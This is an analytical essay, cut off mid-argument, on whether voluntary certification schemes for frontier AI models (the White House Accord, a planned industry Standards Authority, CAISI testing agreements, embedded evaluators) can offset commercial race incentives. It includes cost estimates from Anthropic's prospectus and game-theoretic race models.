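# Whether voluntary certification of frontier AI models can counter commercial incentives to release the most powerful systems

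## Voluntary certification of frontier models and the schemes that exist

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies train them, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In the United States, these developers decide when to release a new model. Outside testing before release is voluntary, and a developer that takes part can withdraw at any time, as Sexton points out in *Check Before Launch* (2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way.

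Voluntary certification is a proposal for an independent check, not required by law, on a developer's decision to release a model. An outside body examines the model, or the company that built it, and states whether it meets criteria set in advance. During 2026, the White House and developers announced several similar schemes. These differ considerably, and some have little to do with certification in any strict sense.

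National Law Review, a legal news site, observed that a company may have an enormous financial incentive to deploy a new model quickly, even when its tests have found unresolved risks. Voluntary certification has to counter that incentive even though the developer may decline it, or undergo it and then ignore the result.

### Five terms and one imagined model

Much of the confusion about the current schemes comes from people using the words evaluation, audit and certification loosely. As a hypothetical example, suppose today is 1 February and a developer called Calder plans to release a model, Calder-4, on 1 March.

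An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Calder's staff test Calder-4 on a hundred software systems with known weaknesses, and it breaks into thirty. Outsiders could run the same test. In both cases the result is a measurement, and someone still has to decide whether thirty is too many.

An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, with access to non-public information. Calder claims that its filters stop customers from using the model to hack strangers, and that its staff report every failed test to a safety committee. An auditing firm reads the internal logs, interviews employees and attacks the filters itself. It finds that the filters stop 94 out of 100 attacks and that two failed tests never reached the committee.

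Certification adds a judgment on whether a system meets criteria set in advance. Suppose a standards body had already required any model that can break into more than twenty of the hundred systems to sit behind filters that work 99 times in 100. Calder-4 doesn't meet this requirement, so the certifier withholds the certificate. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a study by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, describes certification in much the same way, as an independent body's statement that a system "has successfully met some pre-established criteria". An independent evaluation therefore has to come first. The agency thought that a voluntary regime, if rigorous and independent enough, could help buyers navigate the market and lead companies to compete on trustworthiness.

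Accreditation applies to the auditing firm or the certifier. A higher body reviewed Calder's auditor a year earlier, approved its staff and methods, and added it to a list, but that approval is not evidence about Calder-4.

So far nothing prevents Calder from launching on 1 March without its certificate. A licence requirement would, because it would be legally binding. NTIA treated mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing and found its commenters split over it. OpenAI was among those who supported licences for future generations of the most capable models. Others warned that licensing would protect large incumbents, since start-ups can less easily bear the cost. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the United States has no such licence, but the MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would create one.

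### Certifying a model and certifying a company

A certificate for Calder-4 would cover the model and its filters as they stood on the day of the test. It would soon be out of date, because developers adjust their models after release, connect them to new tools and loosen filters that annoy customers. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told NTIA that audits before deployment may miss how a system behaves once people use it in particular settings. A scheme that certifies models therefore needs a rule for how much a model may change before it needs retesting.

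A certificate for Calder itself would cover the company's procedures: who runs the tests, who reads the results, who may object, and what happens after an objection. It would carry over to Calder-5 and could also cover models that Calder uses internally but has not released. National Law Review made a reasonable case for this approach. A rule requiring effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than one about how to build a model, because the technology changes quickly.

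The weakness is that a company can follow its procedures exactly and still release a dangerous model, if the procedures allow it. Suppose Calder's own policy requires its filters to hold 90 times in 100, and they hold 94 times. An auditor checking whether Calder's controls work as Calder intends would have to pass them, but would have to fail them on the same logs under the outside standard of 99. The value of a company certificate therefore depends mostly on the standard behind it, and especially on whether the company wrote that standard.

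### What would count as an effect on a release

Suppose that one of these schemes applies to Calder-4. Compared with what Calder would have done anyway, does the scheme change what it releases, when, to whom, or with which safeguards? The comparison with "anyway" is the hard part. If Calder moves its launch to April because its data centre is late, and an audit happens to finish in March, the audit delayed nothing. The possible effects, from weakest to strongest, are these:

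1. Disclosure: Calder releases the model as planned, and customers or the public learn something about its risks that they would not have learned otherwise.
2. Added safeguards: the model goes out on time to everyone, behind better filters or closer monitoring of accounts.
3. Limited release: only selected customers get the model, for example companies that defend computer networks.
4. Delay: the model goes out later than it would have done.
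5. No release: Calder keeps the model from customers altogether.

The steps are ordered roughly by how much each costs the developer in sales. The order is not exact because a week's delay costs less than shutting out most customers for a year.

Some effects of certification would not be visible. If Calder knows in January that an auditor will attack its filters in February, it may strengthen them beforehand, and the auditor then finds little to change. A hesitant developer may also release a model sooner with a certificate than without one, which a count of withheld models would miss. A model withheld from customers may still be used inside the company that built it, which is called internal deployment.

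### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document titled White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order of the same day made "super intelligence" the administration's official term for artificial intelligence, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

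The signatories committed themselves to four layers of control, in wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

- Internal controls. Each company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The Accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the danger that a model hacks into systems in ways nobody meant it to.
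- An internal team. It makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An external auditor or evaluator. This independent party assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
- A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and from the auditors, and see to it that the company deals with what they found.

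In the terms above, this is an audit of a company's processes (the 94-in-100 case). The auditor checks whether the controls work as the company itself intended.

The standards are not legally binding, though Trump called them "morally binding" and spoke of "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. National Law Review noted that the page includes no penalties, no federal agency to supervise the companies and no government certification process. The page also has no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence, no required methods, no duty to publish their findings and no rule for what the board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

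That last omission matters most for a release decision. The committee has some value because it takes a bad finding from the technology department to directors whose job is to oversee management, and National Law Review rightly counted this among the Accord's significant features. But the directors would comply with the Accord whether they delayed the model, asked for better filters, or noted the report and let the launch go ahead.

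The signatories said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. For now, the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is handling the follow-up. On 3 December its members met the signatories, and the White House announced dates for the next steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them from a Reuters report. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

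Under this timetable, the minimum standards arrive up to a month after the auditors, so an auditor who starts promptly may have only the company's existing policies to measure it against. The companies "hire" the auditor, so they both choose and pay it. The White House statement, which The Standard also carried, gives the auditor a newly worded task, to "monitor model safety". Taken literally, this is broader than checking whether controls operate as intended, because it would let an auditor say that the controls work and the model is still dangerous. It is unclear whether anyone intended the difference, and the contracts that the companies sign with their auditors will probably matter more than either phrase.

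Press accounts also differ on how firm the dates are. Hashim and colleagues described the end of December as a deadline the task force had set for developers, while Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to it. Neither account mentions a consequence for missing it. In early December the first date had not yet arrived, so the Accord had no track record to judge.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

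Three of the Accord's signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are separately planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two on the body, an idea that came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

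Apart from OpenAI's confirmation, nearly everything known about the Authority comes from that report and its unnamed sources. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified the report.

李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the same report, describes the Authority's four planned functions most fully. The Authority would support third-party testing of models before deployment; write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents; specify what developers' earlier voluntary commitments require in practice, including those made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024; and approve auditors and auditing organisations. News reports call this last function "certifying" auditors, but in the terms used here it is accreditation, because it approves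 the auditor and would not by itself produce a certificate for any model.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. Some members wanted more testing than the government's own centre provides, according to 李, but how the two bodies would divide the work was unsettled. The membership rules and the definition of a frontier model were also undecided. The founders modelled the Authority on FINRA, the body through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself, but the Authority's enforcement powers "have not been set out", according to Stan. Nobody can tell whether the Authority could affect a release without knowing whether it could expel a member or publish the fact that a member released against its advice, or could only circulate good practice.

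Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the founders of the Authority. 李 reported that Meta and many developers of open models (models that anyone can download and run) were not expected in the first round of assessments, although the standards might apply to them later if their models crossed a capability threshold. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and believes each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The Authority may therefore begin with at least one large rival outside it, which would be free to release models while members wait.

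Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, also criticised the plan, accusing the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In his view, everyone agrees that guardrails are needed, and the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. His concern has some force, because the same companies would found the Authority, probably fund it, and help decide which competitors' models need assessment. 李 reports that a person with experience of the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, objected that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new organisation without solving the problem.

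The three companies first sought a body with federal oversight, and turned to one of their own when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 added that Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new oversight, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything further.

Candidates to lead the Authority reportedly included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Reports conflict on whether the companies had approached them. The Authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026.

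### Testing agreements with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is a small unit of the US Commerce Department that evaluates AI models. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and since October 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has by far the longest record of testing among the arrangements described here.

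In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had held agreements since 2024, renegotiated theirs. This made five participating developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta was not among them. Under the agreements, government evaluators test models before public release and may continue testing afterwards. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

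Developers give evaluators deep access, frequently including versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Testing a model with its safeguards on mostly measures the safeguards. To learn what a thief could do with the model, or what a customer could do after getting around the safeguards, evaluators need a version without them.

The effects described in the announcement are modest. CAISI said the benefits of the agreements included "voluntary product improvements", which correspond to added safeguards in the order given earlier. It mentioned no pass mark and claimed no power to hold a model back. The centre also has few resources and no permanent basis in law. Sexton put its budget at $15 million, which he considered too small to assess models systematically, and called for at least $100 million a year.

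Federal money does not make the centre fully independent either, because political considerations have affected its staffing, even though developers do not choose its staff. White House officials worried about director Collin Burns's ties to his former employer, Anthropic, and he was out four days into the job, according to Tom's Hardware. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Another edition of that Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, although disclosure, the weakest of the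 five effects, depends on publication.

CAISI also takes part in a second voluntary arrangement, which Trump ordered in June 2026 as Executive Order 14409 and which concerns models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies build a classified test, and any model that crosses a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The federation objects that this leaves no outsider to catch mistakes, and proposes adding federally funded research centres as assessors because they take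 no money from developers.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed the testing framework in August. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The 30 days of government access are the only feature of any current scheme that directly addresses release timing. But a developer that knows about them can avoid delaying its launch by running the government's access alongside its own final tests.

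How voluntary these arrangements are in practice is debatable. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5, which in effect suspended access to it worldwide. By Sexton's account, another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in its earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton concluded that the White House already has a standing veto over releases, and Hashim and colleagues likewise thought that the licence in Schiff's bill would in effect formalise the administration's present approach. They may be right, but the suspension did not come out of the testing scheme, and the earlier evaluations did not protect Anthropic from it. The suspension therefore shows that the government can pull a model from the market, but it is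 poor evidence that a voluntary test can do so.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay with a three-part plan for slowing the industry. He committed Anthropic to the first part whatever other companies did. In the post that ETV Bharat quotes, he promised third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

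An embedded evaluator differs from an ordinary auditor mainly by being present earlier and for longer. Calder's auditor arrives in February, asks for documents and leaves. An embedded evaluator would have been there in the autumn, while Calder-4 was still in training, and would have heard about the two failed tests from the people who ran them. The evaluator could also examine internal deployment, which a test shortly before launch is too late to catch.

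The promise, as reported, is about access, which makes it harder for a developer to hide a problem. ETV Bharat reported no terms for what happens after an evaluator finds one: whether the evaluator may publish, whom it may tell, whether the company must respond, or who can end the arrangement. Those terms determine whether the pledge can lead to more than disclosure inside the company.

### The schemes compared

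The table shows the schemes as they stood in early December 2026. It includes the June executive order because that scheme has its own standard and assessors.

| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who picks and pays the assessor | Access | Who may publish | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The companies; minimum internal standards due by 31 January 2027 | The company hires the auditor | Not specified | No duty to publish; reports go to a board committee | Only if the company decides so |
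| Standards Authority (planned) | The Authority, which the developers are founding | Undecided; the Authority would approve auditors | Undecided | Undecided | Powers not set out |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI designs its evaluations; no pass mark announced | Government evaluators, on a federal budget | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November | No power announced |
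| Executive Order 14409 | The director of the National Security Agency, in secret | Government agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The threshold is classified | No; taking part is voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | None reported | No terms reported | Permanent and employee-level | No terms reported | No such power reported |

None of these schemes issues a certificate for a frontier model. The Accord produces audit reports for a board, and CAISI produces measurements. The executive order labels models that are powerful enough to need scrutiny, which is nearly the opposite of certifying them. Embedded evaluators get workspace and system access, and the Standards Authority would approve auditors. Some proposals come closer to a certificate, including the AI Assurance Levels (a scale for how much confidence an audit can support) and state legislation on private verification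 bodies that a government would approve.

If the Standards Authority wrote criteria in advance and approved auditors to apply them, and the Accord's signatories hired those auditors, a favourable report would be a certificate in NTIA's sense. The reports about the Authority came out a few days before the companies signed the Accord, and it is unclear whether the Authority's founders intend such a link. The arrangement would be awkward for Meta, which signed the Accord but would have to accept auditors approved by a body that its competitors had set up.

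## The case that competition defeats voluntary checks

Suppose Calder holds Calder-4 back for a month so that an auditor can finish checking it, while a rival starts selling a new model. Some of Calder's customers will try the rival's model, and some of those will stay with it. Managers at both companies can foresee that whichever company waits would lose customers to the other. Each company may prefer that both models get checked and still refuse to be the one that waits. On this view, developers will accept voluntary checks that fit inside their launch schedules and will avoid or abandon those that would delay a launch.

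The argument holds even if every developer is careful, because a careful company faces the same pressure as a careless one and may tell itself that the world is better off with its model than with a rival's. This is partly why people with quite different interests make the argument.

### Who makes the argument

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued against relying on self-regulation alone in the Brookings Institution article *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, reached the same conclusion in *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published two days after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. He welcomed the promises but asked Congress for a "legislative backstop", an industry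 body with legal authority to set and enforce rules. He also pointed to competition from companies that had made no such promises. Labs "can slow down as much as they want", he wrote, while businesses go on exploring open models, most of them Chinese.

Dario Amodei agrees with Wheeler and Nguyen, and because he runs an AI company and they don't, his agreement is closer to an admission. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called that race "very real" and outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and a slower pace at the frontier generally.

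A voluntary promise binds only the company that makes it. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on later ones, with an exception for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It can't make that promise for Google or xAI, and only a law can bind a company that doesn't want to promise anything. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is only about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he would accept if his rivals had to observe it too. This is roughly what the competition argument predicts, although Anthropic's rule concerns internal use rather than release, and Amodei calls it an experiment, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

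Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus the same way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In his summary, Anthropic will host embedded evaluators unilaterally but regards pacing as something that either the whole industry must do or nobody should. Critics also fault Anthropic for abandoning its pledge to pause, a dispute that Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

There are two reasons to be careful about relying on Amodei here. First, he accepts only part of the argument, because he thinks a "Race to the Top", in which recruits and customers reward responsible companies, is a powerful way to counteract the race to the bottom. Second, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, doubts that Anthropic wants a strong law. Common Dreams reported him as saying that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would override some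 state laws and restrict the government's ability to block dangerous models. If he is right, the essay is poor evidence of what Anthropic would accept from Congress. But a developer that waits could still lose customers, and Anthropic's finances are better evidence of that than its essays.

Nguyen's point about open models is a problem for his own remedy as well as for Amodei's. An American law would bind Anthropic and Google but not Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Competition therefore weakens legal checks too, though less than voluntary ones, because a law leaves fewer rivals free to release unchecked models.

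### What the newest models earn

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

This number measures how quickly customers move to a new model, not how many would have left without one. When Anthropic replaces one version of Claude with another, much of the old version's revenue moves to the new one. A company that replaced all its models every five months would report 100 percent even if no customer had considered a rival.

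Anthropic also makes the competition argument directly in its prospectus, telling investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not ...". It added that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports, and that new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies have a legal motive to be candid in a prospectus, but also to list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that such long lists are common. The warning is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers consider a slowdown plausible, but little evidence of how large it would be.

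Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026, and it owes this money regardless of business conditions, Yeni Şafak reports. A New York Times tally cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reaches $807 billion, but it includes agreements that depend on conditions such as how much capacity the suppliers deliver. Anthropic will spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The SpaceXAI contracts come to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.

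Customers, by contrast, mostly pay for what they use and can use less the next month. Slower growth could therefore strain Anthropic's cash and raise its risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's report on the filing. Growth had already slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third.

Still, Anthropic is far from needing revenue from every launch to cover its bills. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Its shareholders also have less power than usual. The founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board, and the company's legal form requires it to weigh the public benefit against profit. If competition changes a release decision at Anthropic, the pressure will probably come more from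 customers and suppliers than from a shareholder revolt. Developers without such protections may feel more pressure.

The incentive also depends on how long a lead lasts, because a month's delay uses up more of a short lead than a long one. None of the paid offerings from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept market leadership for long, according to Yeni Şafak. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American developers are usually at most a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. Google had released four frontier models in the weeks before he wrote. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a discussion forum post, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) forecasts that Anthropic will end up with less than one month of lead to spend on safety.

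Open models are also close behind, trailing the best closed models by about four months, according to an Epoch AI research institute estimate cited by Yeni Şafak. A one-month audit would therefore use up about a quarter of the closed models' lead. But open models haven't yet won over the customers who pay most. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, they handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13 percent in April, while Anthropic still took nearly two thirds of the spending.

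### What a one-month delay would cost

These figures give a rough upper bound on the cost of a month's delay. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, a Bloomberg figure that Mowshowitz cites, or $5.6 billion a month. If 80 percent of it came from models under six months old, those models earned about $4.5 billion a month. A month's delay would cost that much only if it wiped out all of that revenue.

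Yeni Şafak doesn't specify which quarter the 80 percent applies to. If it was the second quarter, revenue was about $11.6 billion (since $16.8 billion is 45 percent more), and the same calculation gives $3.1 billion. "More than 80 percent" could also mean 85 or 90, which would raise both results a little.

The real loss from a one-month delay would be much smaller, because Calder-3 would stay on sale while Calder-4 waited for its certificate. Calder would lose only the extra revenue that Calder-4 would have brought in during March.

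For Anthropic, one can estimate that extra revenue by assuming, generously, that all of its third-quarter growth came from new releases. Growth of 45 percent a quarter is about 13 percent a month. A month without that growth would cost Anthropic 13 percent of $5.6 billion, or roughly $0.7 billion, less than a sixth of the upper bound. Anthropic would recover some of this later from customers who had postponed projects until the new model arrived. Some of the growth surely came from other sources, such as new customers for existing models.

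However, the delay is more expensive than this, partly because most of the computing bill stays the same when sales fall. Computing took 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express, and a company that has to pay for servers whether or not anyone uses them loses almost a dollar of profit for every dollar of sales it loses.

A customer may also leave for good. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of 5 percent each. At the third quarter's pace, one such customer would bring in about $3.4 billion a year. If a month's delay drove one of them permanently to OpenAI, Anthropic would lose nearly as much within a year as in the extreme case above. The cost of a delay therefore depends heavily on whether customers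 who try a rival come back, and none of the published figures measures that.

### A condition for when certifying pays

A small game makes the argument more exact. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and comes from no published source. Calder and a rival called Brandt each have a new model ready. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to get it certified first or ship it at once. The symbols are:

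- *V*, the value of the market, which the two companies split equally if they make the same choice;
- *d*, the share of the market that a company gains by shipping while the other waits (the other loses the same share);
- *k*, the cost of getting certified, apart from the lost time;
- *r*, the reward for having a certificate, for example from customers who insist on one;
- *qL*, the expected penalty for shipping without one, where *q* is the chance of a penalty and *L* is its size.

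Calder's results are as follows.

| | Brandt certifies | Brandt ships at once |
|---|---|---|
| Calder certifies | *V*/2 − *k* + *r* | *V*/2 − *dV* − *k* + *r* |
| Calder ships at once | *V*/2 + *dV* − *qL* | *V*/2 − *qL* |

If Brandt certifies, Calder does better by certifying when *V*/2 − *k* + *r* is greater than *V*/2 + *dV* − *qL*. Cancelling *V*/2 and rearranging gives

*r* + *qL* > *dV* + *k*.

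If Brandt ships at once, Calder compares the two entries in the right-hand column and gets the same inequality. So whatever Brandt does, Calder should certify if the reward and the avoided penalty together exceed the lost sales and the cost of the check, and ship at once if they fall short. This inequality, the payoff condition, also determines Brandt's best choice.

Suppose *V* = 100, *d* = 0.1, *k* = 1, *r* = 4 and *qL* = 3. The left side is then 7 and the right side is 11, so both companies ship immediately and each gets 47. Each would get 53 if both certified, but a company that ships while the other certifies gets 57, and the one that certifies gets only 43. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

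If the expected penalty rises to 8, the left side becomes 12 and both certify, because shipping alone now brings 52, less than the 53 from certifying together.

Both companies gain from certifying together whenever *r* + *qL* exceeds *k*, here 1, but each will certify unprompted only when it exceeds *dV* + *k*, here 11. Between 1 and 11, developers could truthfully say that they want certification and still not get certified. The width of that range is *dV*, the sales at stake from going first.

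A scheme can therefore succeed by reducing *d* as well as by raising rewards or penalties. Suppose the check takes a week instead of a month, and the lost share falls proportionally, to 0.025. The right side then falls to 3.5, and both companies certify even with the original reward and penalty. This supports having an auditor work alongside the developer's own final tests, or embedding the evaluator months earlier, so long as the developer would still delay release if the evaluator found a problem.

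A value of 0.1 for *d* is also probably too high for a one-month wait. Over six months at the third quarter's pace, two companies of Anthropic's size would take in about $67 billion. A tenth of that, $6.7 billion, exceeds even the upper bound of $4.5 billion. Leaving aside the auditor's fee, a certificate that delayed an Anthropic release by one month would have to bring in, or save in penalties, about $0.7 billion on the milder estimate and $4.5 billion on the extreme one. These are large sums for each model, but they don't establish that competition must win. A two-week check would have to earn about half as much.

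Calder's calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose an uncertified Calder-4 has a 1 percent chance of helping somebody do damage worth 2,000 in the same units. The expected harm is 20, but Calder counts only the 3 it expects to pay. If the victims could recover all their losses, *qL* would be 20, and certifying would be the better choice by a wide margin. The harm could double or triple without changing Calder's decision, unless the penalty or Calder's own concern about the harm rose with it. Some developers do seem to care about such harm, and a game with only monetary payoffs will underestimate how likely they are to certify.

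The game also ends after one round, whereas developers release several models a year. Calder and Brandt could each agree to certify for as long as the other does. With the original numbers, a company that broke the agreement would gain 4 once and then lose 6 in every later round, so it would keep to the agreement if it valued the next round at least 40 percent as much as the current one. That condition is easy to meet, but two others are harder. Each company must be able to see whether the other really waited, and no third company can release a model in the meantime. Meta has stayed outside the Standards Authority's plans and Chinese developers outside all of them, so the second of these conditions does not hold at present.

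### Published models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, which would leave every team with nothing. If the race ends safely, each losing team gets less than the winner, by an amount called enmity.

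Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. For each team, winning safely is worth 1 and a safe win by its rival is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The trailing team does better by undercutting when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can't choose a safety level above Δ/*e* without giving its rival a reason to undercut it. With *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, while a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster.

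In one respect this argument is stronger than the payoff condition, because the teams cut corners even though a disaster would ruin them too. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them, and when they know more about one another's capabilities. If that last finding carried over to certification, a scheme that published how capable each new model was could intensify the race by showing rivals how close they were. Publishing whether a model's safeguards held would not have this drawback.

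The main weakness is the assumption that the race has one winner and then stops. A developer that loses the lead in October 2026 can release another model in December. The assumption fits a race towards a decisive system, such as the first AI able to build its successors unaided, better than it fits an ordinary product launch. The decisive case still matters, because Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is to automate AI development in this way, and that the company will lose to rivals if it fails.

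The Anh Han and co-authors have studied the problem with evolutionary game theory, in which companies copy the strategies of those that do well instead of calculating their own best move. *To regulate or not* (2019) sets out their basic model. Pairs of companies go through rounds of development, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Each company either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Ignoring them is faster, but it risks a disaster and, in each round, being found out.

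A later overview, *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), divides the results into three regions according to how dangerous the shortcuts are. When the danger is great enough, safe conduct is best for society and companies adopt it on their own. When the danger is small, speed is best for society and companies choose it. In between, safe conduct would be better for society but companies don't choose it, and regulation is needed only there. This middle region corresponds to the range from 1 to 11 in the game above. Competition therefore doesn't always defeat safety in this model, a limit that supporters of the competition argument sometimes leave out.

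A regulator may not know which region it is in. Punishing all unsafe conduct reduces danger in the middle region but also suppresses useful innovation where the shortcuts were harmless, according to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022). *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes an alternative in which companies choose whether to make a binding agreement to act safely, and the other companies or an institution penalise only those that break it. This arrangement led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario in the paper.

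That result is probably the best theoretical support for a voluntary scheme, and it comes from the same family of models as the case against. But only joining is voluntary in the model. Once a company has pledged, somebody can punish it. The White House Accord has no penalties, and the founders of the Standards Authority haven't said what powers it will have. A pledge with no sanction doesn't change *qL*, except perhaps by adding some embarrassment. The result is also calculated from assumed payoffs rather than based on observations of companies. And the model assumes that companies copy successful strategies, which may describe a large industry better than five frontier developers whose executives watch each other closely.

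### A certificate that can be refused

Defenders of voluntary certification can reasonably object that the payoff condition assumes the certificate will be granted and the company's reputation will stay fixed. Neither assumption is realistic, and dropping them changes the result in both directions.

Let *p* be the chance that the certifier says yes. If it says no, suppose that Calder has already lost the month, ships anyway and faces the same expected penalty as an uncertified company. The condition for seeking certification becomes

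*p*(*r* + *qL*) > *dV* + *k*.

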